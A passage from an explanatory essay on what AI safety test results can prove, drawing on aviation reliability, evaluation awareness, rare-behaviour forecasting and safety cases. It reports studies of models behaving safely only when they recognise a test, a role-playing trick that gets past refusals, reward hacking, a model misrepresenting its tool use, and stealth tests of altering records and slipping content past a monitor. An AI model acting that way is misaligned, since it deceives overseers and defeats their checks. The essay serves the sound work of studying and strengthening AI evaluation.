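None of this applies to the claim that a model *never* responds harmfully, since a single failure refutes it. For this reason, Kaur treats separately the question of whether a model can produce an output at all. If a procedure has only a 5% chance of wrongly reporting such an output, a reproduced finding can favour "capable" over "incapable" by about 20 to 1. A test that finds no such output barely changes the odds if a capable model would rarely produce it anyway. One harmful response in 520 can therefore refute the claim that a model never responds harmfully while supporting the claim that it does so less than 1% of the time.

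A few failures can make testers *more* confident that a failure rate is low. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) studied software whose test results may depend on one another, and found that observing failures can allow confidence in an upper limit on the failure rate to grow towards 100%. If every test might simply repeat the result of the one before, 10,000 successes may provide no more evidence than one. A failure followed by more successes rules out that possibility.

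### Systems that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this requirement is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

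They calculated what someone with no prior opinion about a system's reliability could conclude from seeing it run without failure. If the system has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s), so it has only an even chance of lasting another t hours. The earlier formula for prompts gives nearly the same answer. After 520 harmless responses, there is an even chance that the next 521 will all be harmless.

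By this formula, testers must observe a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of a billion more. After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of a billion more is about one in a million. In his slides *Assurance For Safety Critical IA Systems*, the computer scientist John Rushby treats 100,000 hours of testing as achievable. That raises the chance to about one in 10,000, which he calls negligible.

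Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail once. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

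Fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem, because testers tend to find the faults that cause the most frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program that failed on 98% of inputs after programmers fixed its first bug and on 0.08% after they fixed its sixth. If the program kept improving at the same rate, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to meet the aviation standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Each repair could also introduce a new fault.

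Some systems are easier to test than an aircraft's flight controls, which process about ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a month and testers could check each input in a tenth of a second, they could test it to the same standard in 16 days. The difficulty depends on how many times a system will run in use compared with how many times testers can run it first. A developer who runs three million clean trials can rule out a harm rate above one in a million, but a model at that rate would still produce about 1,000 harmful responses in a billion requests.

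### Evidence from before the test

Testers can claim more from the same result if they already had good reasons for confidence. Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers have applied to self-driving cars, requires only a limited statement of that confidence, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000." Many sets of prior probabilities fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

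Suppose a developer is 90% confident before testing that a model's harm rate is at most one in a million, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at most one in 1,000. Even under the most pessimistic assumption, that the remaining 10% is the chance of a rate just above one in 1,000, about 750 clean trials would be enough, instead of 2,995. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly finds that high prior confidence could make the required amount of failure-free driving feasible.

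But the conclusion depends mostly on the 90%, which the developer has to justify. Littlewood and Strigini considered relying on a development method's past record. If ten earlier products all achieved the required reliability, and we started with no opinion about the method, there is still a one in 12 chance that the next will fall short. Usually, nobody knows whether the earlier products were that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining a good record with a long test with no failures helps only slightly. Zhao, Salako and colleagues, writing about self-driving cars, call it an open question how to combine testing with other evidence in practice.

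Prior evidence also has to address possible flaws in the testing itself. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) separates statistical confidence, which is based on the amount of testing and allows for chance variation, from confidence that the test procedure is sound. A million badly chosen trials give high statistical confidence without any evidence that the procedure is sound.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI. Bloomfield and Rushby think testing alone is enough only for everyday levels of risk. For conventional critical systems, engineers also rely on a thorough understanding of how each component works, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider that infeasible for AI. They therefore recommend surrounding AI components with guards and several layers of defence, so that safety depends on the AI as little as possible. The British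 nuclear industry's guidelines took a similar approach to software in the early 1990s. According to Littlewood and Strigini, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate safety mechanisms.

Suppose a model responds harmfully to one request in 1,000, and a separate filter catches 99% of its harmful responses. If the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, a harmful response would get through on only one request in 100,000. Testing that combined rate directly would take about 300,000 trials with no failures. Testing the two rates separately would take about 3,000 prompts for the model and about 300 harmful responses for the filter.

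The calculation fails if the model and the filter tend to make mistakes on the same requests. In experiments where separate teams wrote programs for the same task, the programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure makes another's more likely. For example, a harmful request in Welsh might get past both the model and the filter. To measure how often both fail, testers would have to look for rare joint failures, which they were trying to avoid.

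### A null result in the laboratory

A trial that compares two groups can also be uninformative when the outcome it counts is rare. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether language models help people with little laboratory experience carry out work resembling the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without language models. Neither the assessors nor the analysts knew who was in which group.

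The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people (5.2%) in the model group succeeded, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Because the trial had only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups was wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

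Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, assuming rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Afterwards, they calculated how likely the trial was to detect smaller effects, given how few people succeeded. If the models had raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the increase. Even for an increase to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

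Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. The model group was ahead at 21 of 22 procedural steps, and 68.8% of its members completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% in the internet group. The researchers also pooled results from all five tasks in the trial, which included using a pipette and measuring RNA. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. They added this analysis after the trial because so few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis with the same result.

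The trial is reasonable evidence against a very large effect on a typical task, such as a fivefold increase in a novice's chances of success. But a developer who had decided beforehand that doubling those chances would be unacceptable couldn't use it to show the models were safe. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their figures as a worst case. Newer models may help more, and so may the same models when more skilled people use them. The participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access to them never uploaded an image for a model to analyse.

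## Does behaviour under test predict behaviour in use?

The developer's 520 clean responses put an upper limit of 0.57% on the harm rate only if the prompts are typical of what users will ask. Suppose that all 520 prompts are single messages, but 5% of real requests come at the end of long conversations. The 0.57% limit then applies only to single messages. The harm rate for long conversations could be as high as 100%, so the limit for all requests is 0.95 × 0.57% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 5.5%. A million clean responses to single messages would reduce this only to about 5%. If every real request came at the end of a long conversation, the test would put no limit on the harm rate in use.

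To get a useful limit, the developer has to add a premise. Suppose the model treats any given request the same way in use as in the test, and no kind of request is more than ten times as common in use as among the test prompts. The harm rate in use can then be at most ten times the rate in the test, which gives a limit of 5.7%. This premise assumes fairly little, but it can still fail in two ways. Users may send kinds of request that the test left out, or the model may treat the same request differently because its context has changed. The 520 test responses can't rule out either failure, because they would look the same whether or not it had happened.

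### Different requests, tools and dates

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared test results with what the same models later did in ChatGPT. One set of tests, Challenging Prompts, uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored 0.0% for extremist content on these prompts. In ordinary use, the rate of extremist content was 0.1 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5 and 4.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4.

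For other kinds of content, the same tests gave rates far higher than those in use, as we would expect from prompts chosen to elicit bad responses. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content in response to 5.7% of the relevant test prompts, but in only 0.039% of its responses in use. The tests also predicted poorly whether one model would do better in use than the model before it. Among 13 cases where the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the test results changed in the same direction in only seven.

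The format of a test question also matters. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models multiple-choice safety questions and then the same questions without the answer options. Without the options, the models scored 19.6 percentage points better on questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and 4.8 points better on questions about social bias. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, since a program read off the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open ones. But users rarely give a model a list of answers to choose from, so the multiple-choice score is probably less relevant to behaviour in use.

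Developers also build models into larger systems. Gringras compared six models answering directly with the same models inside three kinds of scaffolding. Two kinds made little difference on average. The third, which splits a task among several copies of the model and combines their answers, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. The splitting step usually dropped the answer options, so the copies answered a different question from the benchmark's. The effect also varied widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, this scaffolding made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better, so no single correction would convert unscaffolded scores into scaffolded ones.

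Gringras built the test software largely with Opus 4.6, one of the models it tested, and would like an independent team to repeat the work. The benchmarks also cover fairly mild faults, and nobody knows whether tests for severe ones are as sensitive to format. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a similar gap for capabilities, between what AI agents' benchmark scores suggest they can do and what they do reliably in real tasks.

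Even a test that matched real use perfectly at release would gradually stop matching it. A new version can behave quite differently from the last one. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the rate of hateful content in ChatGPT rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 responses. Williams and colleagues also found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions while they were in use, and users may have changed what they asked for.

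### Models that recognise tests

These differences would matter even if no model could tell a test from real use, but many models can, at least some of the time. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested, and their measurements of it vary widely with the method used.

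One way to find out whether models can tell tests from real use is to ask them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use in *EvalDetectBench*, with questions such as whether the conversation seemed to come from someone with a genuine need. They calculated how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones, so later models may well do better.

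These scores show what a model can do when asked, but it may never consider the question unprompted. Relying on them also means assuming that the model answers honestly, which Li and colleagues say nobody has tested. And the scores depend on which real conversations the researchers use. All the models tended to judge conversations written by Claude models to be more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models.

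Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness in three ways and compared ordinary ChatGPT conversations with tests for scheming and for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

| Measure | Ordinary conversations | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 calls the transcript a test when asked | 5.4% | 98.9% or more |
| GPT-5.2 writes in its reasoning that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
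| GPT-5.2 reasons about how someone will oversee or score its work | 0.12% | 61.9% to 76.0% |

To recognise tests, GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write the answer to a file called solution.py. It recognised capability tests about as easily as alignment tests when asked, but didn't mention them in its reasoning.

Counting written remarks can underestimate awareness, because a model may recognise a test without saying so in writing. Li and colleagues cite a study by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the possibility of a test in up to a third of runs. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned it in under 1% of runs, but there was no clear sign that they were unaware. Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from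 20% to 80% during training. If a model's test results improve while its awareness rises that much, some of the improvement may come from recognising the tests.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to draw a conclusion about a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

Recognising a test distorts the result only if the model then behaves differently. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, gave models 313 harmful requests combined with a role-playing trick meant to get round their refusals. Mistral Large gave a safe response to 3% of them, and DeepSeek-V3 to 55%. When the researchers told the models they were being formally evaluated, these figures rose to 78% and 100%. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, gave safe responses to 5% with or without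 this notice. The notice also described the subject of the evaluation and its possible consequences, so the larger models may have taken it partly as an instruction to be careful.

In other versions of the experiment, the models had to work out that they were being tested from records of their five most recent test questions. DeepSeek-R1 recognised the test in 92% of cases but gave a safe response in only 7%. When the researchers added a false statement that this was not an evaluation, Mistral Large recognised the test in its written reasoning in only 6% of cases, yet gave safe responses in 72%. It may have recognised the test more often than it wrote, or the record of earlier harmful requests may have made it cautious for some other reason. Testers can therefore treat a recognition rate as a warning that their results may be distorted, but they can't use it to calculate by how much.

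The cause of the model's suspicion also matters. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If the request itself looks like a test, it will look like one in real use too, and the model will probably respond in the same way. But if unrealistic files or tools made the model suspicious, it will not be suspicious in real use and may no longer behave well. A model may also behave worse in a test than in real use, because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

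### "Safe" and "safe when tested"

If a model recognises every test, clean results can't separate the hypothesis "The model is safe" from the hypothesis "The model is safe when it recognises a test and harmful otherwise", just as a null result can't separate a missing capability from a concealed one. The second hypothesis has the same form as Goodman's claim that emeralds are grue. Kaur adds that combining many tests doesn't help if the model makes one decision about how to behave once it infers that it is in a test. All the results then reflect that decision, and together they can't provide more information than it would.

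But testers can investigate the second hypothesis in a way that nobody can investigate grue. A model can behave differently in tests only if something about them differs from real use, and testers can try to remove the differences. Williams and colleagues did this by simulating deployment. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had the model they were testing write the next response. GPT-5.2 called these conversations tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for ordinary use, and therefore at most about 14% of the time.

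To see how much this could help, suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise responds harmfully 1% of the time. If the model recognises 99% of test prompts, a test with 520 prompts has only about a 5% chance of eliciting at least one harmful response. If the model recognises only 14% of them, the chance is about 99%. In Mayo's terms, only the second test is a severe test of the claim that the model isn't hiding behaviour of this kind.

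These figures may be too optimistic for a new model. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness on conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun, but a new model tested before release has to continue conversations that an older model began. Li and colleagues found that conversations kept traces of the model that wrote them even after another model had rewritten up to nine of the last messages. A new model might detect these traces. A simulation also can't reveal misbehaviour that occurs only in situations missing from the sample.

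Researchers can also intervene inside a model. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which weakening or strengthening the internal activity associated with recognising tests changed behaviour relevant to safety. If a model behaves worse when researchers suppress its recognition of tests, that supports "safe when tested" over "safe". If its behaviour stays the same, that supports "safe", provided the suppression worked. Outsiders usually can't do this with commercial models because they lack access to the models' internal workings.

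Observing the model after release can also separate the hypotheses, but only once users have been exposed to the risk, and only if the developer measures the right thing. In response to the objection that companies already monitor their products, *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that figures such as clicks and the number of returning users show whether a product meets the company's goals, but can't confirm a claim about alignment.

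Without evidence of these kinds, any preference for "safe" must come from the prior probabilities. Most people would give the grue hypothesis a tiny prior probability because nothing they know about emeralds suggests it. But we know that some models recognise tests and that some behave differently when they do, so "safe when tested" deserves to be taken much more seriously.

### Predicting results before seeing them

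A developer who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do in situations nobody has tried yet. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), a proposal written for the research organisation GovAI, Alan Chan suggests that regulators check this directly through a "prediction evaluation".

In Chan's example, a developer submits a model and its test results to a regulator, which then writes a more varied set of tests for the same kind of task. The regulator describes the new tests in detail but doesn't let the developer run them. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed at each task, and the regulator then runs the tests and compares the results with the predictions. If the predictions are little better than chance, the regulator can ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release.

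Chan suggests that "chance" would mean about 50% accuracy for yes-or-no questions, but this standard is too low if one answer is much more common. If a model succeeds at only 5% of tasks, a developer who always predicts failure will be right 95% of the time without understanding the model. A better standard, which Chan also suggests, is to compare the developer's predictions with those of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size. Underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating one, but Chan notes that a regulator who punishes underestimates more heavily will encourage developers to exaggerate. The regulator could reduce this problem by judging developers' reasoning as well as their predictions.

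Chan isn't sure the exercise is worth the trouble. A developer could simply run the extra tests without predicting the results, and developers may all predict so badly that comparing them is pointless. A more basic limitation is that the developer predicts the results of further tests, not behaviour in use. If a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, a developer could predict every test result correctly and still be wrong about its behaviour in use. Bad predictions are therefore more informative than good ones, because a developer who can't predict the next test probably can't predict what users will encounter either.

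### Forecasting rare behaviour

Differences of scale are easier to handle. A test may use 1,000 prompts, while a popular model answers billions of requests, some of which will be much more likely to draw out harmful responses than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict how dangerous the worst of these requests would be.

They estimate the probability that each request in a small test will get a harmful response, then extrapolate from the highest probabilities to larger numbers of requests. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used for floods and other rare events, suggests that if p is the highest probability among n requests, −ln p should shrink by the same factor each time n becomes ten times larger.

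For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful response, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold step, it will be 3.1 for the worst request in 10,000 and 2.0 for the worst in 100,000, which means probabilities of about 5% and 13%. The developer has learned that the model may have a serious weakness without having seen any request that gets a harmful response more than 1% of the time.

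Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For most of the experiments, they used the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful text, which is quick to calculate but misses other harmful answers. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is good for something so rare, but it means the true value for a forecast of 1% could easily be 0.1% or 10%. Across all forecasts of the worst request, the method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Because the method extrapolates from only the ten highest values, a few unusual requests can change the forecast considerably.

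They also forecast how likely models were, across many different system prompts, to choose options such as seeking power when answering multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But as they acknowledge, a model's multiple-choice answers may not show what it would do when free to act.

The main limitation is that the small set and the large set came from the same source, so the experiments tested what happens when users send more requests of the same kind. Real attackers learn from their failures and change their approach, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues hope that past requests will often resemble future ones, but they didn't test how accurate the forecasts are when future requests differ.

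### Checking forecasts against real use

Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with what happened after release. They simulated the deployment of new models and used the simulated rate of each of 20 categories of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving users about tools, as a forecast. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they made the comparison in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they published forecasts in advance, revised them after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the results, and later corrected two errors in the figures used to check the forecasts. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that the researchers didn't adjust the GPT-5.4 forecasts to fit the results.

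Across the three models, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that put the common ones high and the rare ones low would have a high correlation.

A harder baseline to beat is the forecast that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better overall. Of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate in eight. So it is probably most useful where the rate has changed, though a developer won't know beforehand which categories those are.

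Its worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They calculate that without those differences, their worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. Popper would have considered this explanation legitimate because it can be tested. Williams and colleagues say they have since fixed what they think was the main cause, so their next forecasts should be noticeably better.

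Even an accurate forecast could be falsely reassuring. The same AI grader checked both the simulated and the real conversations for misbehaviour, so if it misses some kind of deception in both, the two rates will still agree. The comparison also left out business customers, coding tools and conversations with attached files. And a simulation of one million conversations would probably not include a failure that happens once in ten million.

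Few people outside OpenAI could repeat the exercise, because it uses private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, which is of some use to an outside auditor but not enough to rely on.

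### Does a good forecast justify the next one?

Suppose a developer's next ten forecasts are all accurate to within a factor of two. As with the lift's 1,000 safe journeys, Salmon could treat this record as a reason to expect another success, but Popper couldn't. By the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to a company's earlier products, the eleventh forecast would have an 11 in 12 chance of being accurate. But the rule applies only if the eleventh model is like the first ten in whatever made those forecasts succeed, and no forecast about the first ten can show that it is.

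So forecasting changes Salmon's question from whether a model will behave in use as it did in a test to whether a method that has predicted behaviour in use will continue to do so. Hume's argument applies equally to both questions, but the second is much easier to answer for anyone willing to learn from experience, because the method has a record. That record includes the sizes of past errors, which the developer can use to set a safety margin. After a 21-fold error, a developer who forecasts one case per 100,000 should be prepared for about 20.

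The developer can also look for signs that the record no longer applies. If a new model recognises simulated conversations much more often than earlier models did, the forecasts for those models are a poor guide to its behaviour. The same is true if it has tools the earlier models lacked, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming their results would hold after a sudden change of that kind. Their record also covers only three releases of closely related models by one company.

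In that record, the simple assumption that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one was about as accurate for GPT-5.4 as the simulation. The assumption was badly wrong for extremist content, which rose from 0.8 to 4.6 cases per 100,000 responses. The simulation correctly predicted a rise, but only to 1.3.

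## How are test results turned into a decision to deploy?

After testing a model, a developer has some null results, perhaps a few failures and some forecasts, and must decide whether to release it. Developers increasingly organise this evidence in a safety case. Writing a good one involves both of the aims that divided Popper and Salmon, because the developer has to show that the evidence supports the claim of safety and also look for anything that would undermine it.

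Engineers have written safety cases for decades, mostly for systems built to a detailed specification. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that these cases could be largely deductive because engineers knew how each part behaved. Developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it, so their safety cases rely much more on induction from tests.

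### Support and doubt in one argument

Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for safety cases. Their *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) describes a case as a tree with one main claim at the top, such as "This model is safe to use inside the company." Argument steps break the main claim into smaller ones, and evidence supports the claims at the bottom. The case should be "indefeasible", meaning no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

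Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a claim about what someone measured from a claim about what the measurement means. For example, an evaluator who finds that a model gave no harmful response to 520 prompts needs further assumptions to claim that its harm rate in use is below 0.6%.

They illustrate the difference with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force examined planes that came back damaged from combat, and found 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines. Adding armour to the fuselage would have been a mistake, because all these planes had survived, so the figures showed where a plane could be hit and still get home. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended armouring the engines instead. A developer who counts only the attacks its monitors caught could make a similar mistake.

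A defeater is a specific doubt about a safety case, such as "The model recognised the test." *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) compares the role of defeaters to that of falsification in science. Until someone has investigated a defeater, the claim it targets counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that one, including the safety case's top-level claim. If the doubt is right, the developer has to change the argument or the system, or record the flaw as a residual risk and show that it is small enough to accept. If the doubt is wrong, the claim stands, and the developer keeps a record of the investigation for later reviewers.

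Popper's black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but a correct defeater may refute much less. If the model did recognise the test, its good behaviour is no longer evidence that it is safe, but it may still be safe.

Some developers build their whole safety case by elimination. They list every reason why the main claim could be false and refute each one. Popper would call these failed attempts to refute the claim, but in a safety case they count as support for it. How much support they give depends on whether the list is complete, and it can't include dangers that nobody has thought of. Salmon had the same problem with his catchall hypothesis. Bloomfield and his co-authors advise developers to deliberately raise doubts about their own cases, because people tend to notice whatever agrees with an argument they have built.

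### Weighing a null result

A claim may be probable after a test only because it was probable before. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask first how much the evidence adds, using what philosophers call a confirmation measure. There are several, and they sometimes rank evidence differently. One comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on breaking codes during the war. If C is the claim and E the evidence, the measure is:

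log [P(E|C) / P(E|not-C)]

The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. It is positive if the evidence supports the claim, negative if the evidence counts against it, and zero if the evidence makes no difference. Because it is a logarithm, we can add the weights of independent results instead of multiplying their ratios.

Let C be the claim "The model lacks the dangerous capability", and consider again the test with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. A null result is 9.5 times as likely if C is true as if it is false, and the base-10 logarithm of 9.5 is 0.98. For the test with a 30% detection rate, the logarithm is only 0.13. Suppose the developer adds the logarithms from independent results and accepts C when the total reaches 2, which corresponds to a combined ratio of 100. Two null results from the better test give 1.96, just short of the threshold, while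 the weaker test would need 16 null results to reach it.

To use this measure, assessors have to ask how surprising the evidence would be if the claim were false. Good showed why this matters with an example about ravens, which Bloomfield and Rushby repeat. Suppose we live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random and it is a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, so the black raven is evidence *against* the claim that all our ravens are black. Someone who checked only whether the bird was consistent with the claim would have wrongly counted it as support.

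Like Popper, Bloomfield and Rushby value a new kind of test more than a repeat of an old one. They advise against treating a numerical score as a rigid pass mark. Assessors can try out different numbers to see what would change their minds, and then make an informal judgement. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), assessors turn to numbers only after they have checked the logic of the case and investigated the defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong.

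### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published a safety case arguing that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outsiders each spent about one day a week for three months reviewing the safety case, and published the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

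DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if its aims were bad, and did not try to show that they were good. Its first premise was that a model with bad aims would need two abilities to cause such harm: stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans, and at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows its own circumstances and can use that knowledge. Its second premise, based on test results, was that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If both premises are true, the conclusion follows deductively.

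The words "at least one" make the argument much easier to support. If we are 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks situational awareness, and the two are independent, we can be 96% confident that it lacks at least one but only 64% confident that it lacks both. The reviewers think DeepMind should have to show that the model lacks both. A model with no situational awareness might find the information it needs in its prompt, and one with no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight.

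The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to a premise behind the first half of the argument, that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Two software failures caused large losses without anyone needing to hide anything. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and, by one estimate, cost Britain alone at least $2 billion. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

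CrowdStrike is the better counterexample because the reviewers had defined severe financial harm as a loss of more than $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than that. Both cases were accidents, so they would be weaker counterexamples if DeepMind restated its premise to cover only deliberate sabotage. They would still show how much damage one approved change can do.

For the second half of the argument, DeepMind had five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The reviewers judged how strongly the results supported each step, using words instead of numbers.

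| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are a good guide to the ability | Moderate support | Weak support |
| The model did poorly on the tasks | Moderate support | Moderate support |
| The model lacks the ability that would matter in deployment | Weak support | Weak support |

In one of the two most informative stealth tests, the model had to do something covertly and then alter the records of it. In the other, it had to word forbidden content so that a monitor wouldn't notice it. A model with the stealth of a highly skilled human should have done better at both. In another test, models tried to steer people towards bad decisions without being noticed, and succeeded 35% to 56% of the time. The reviewers regard this as weak evidence *against* DeepMind's claim, although the test may measure persuasion more than stealth.

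Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were versions of one problem, in which the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests. A model with situational awareness would still probably fail them if it were bad at using tools, or if the ability appeared only when it had a memory of earlier sessions, which most of the tests didn't give it. Failure therefore does little to show that a model lacks situational awareness.

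DeepMind had acknowledged many of these doubts in the original case, including that the tests might be too narrow, that the model might deliberately do badly, and that there were too few human results for comparison. It still expected the case to hold for the near future. The reviewers object that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft.

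It is unclear whether DeepMind used the case to decide anything. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it and reports that an experimental version hadn't reached the capability level that triggers an alert, but DeepMind describes this approach to misalignment as exploratory in its safety framework. The reviewers judged the case as if a deployment depended on it. If DeepMind meant it only as research, some of their complaints, such as the lack of a formal hazard log, are too harsh, but the evidence about deployment would be just as weak. The reviewers also praise DeepMind for setting out its argument more openly than most developers do, which made their criticism possible.

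### Is testing enough?

The reviewers also argue that no set of behavioural tests could be enough for a system this important. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a similar criticism of AI safety cases in general, arguing that they present a system as safe because the developer can't find anything wrong with it just before release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and tests, such as checking what happens when birds hit it, are only part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to collect evidence about risk from the start of development until they withdraw the system. Otherwise, a safety case may become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made.

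This is good advice, but AI developers can't follow it as fully as aircraft engineers can, because they don't understand the parts of a model as well as engineers understand the parts of an engine. Records of how a developer chose its training data and responded to earlier failures would strengthen a safety case, but the developer would still depend heavily on tests.

### Numbers or words

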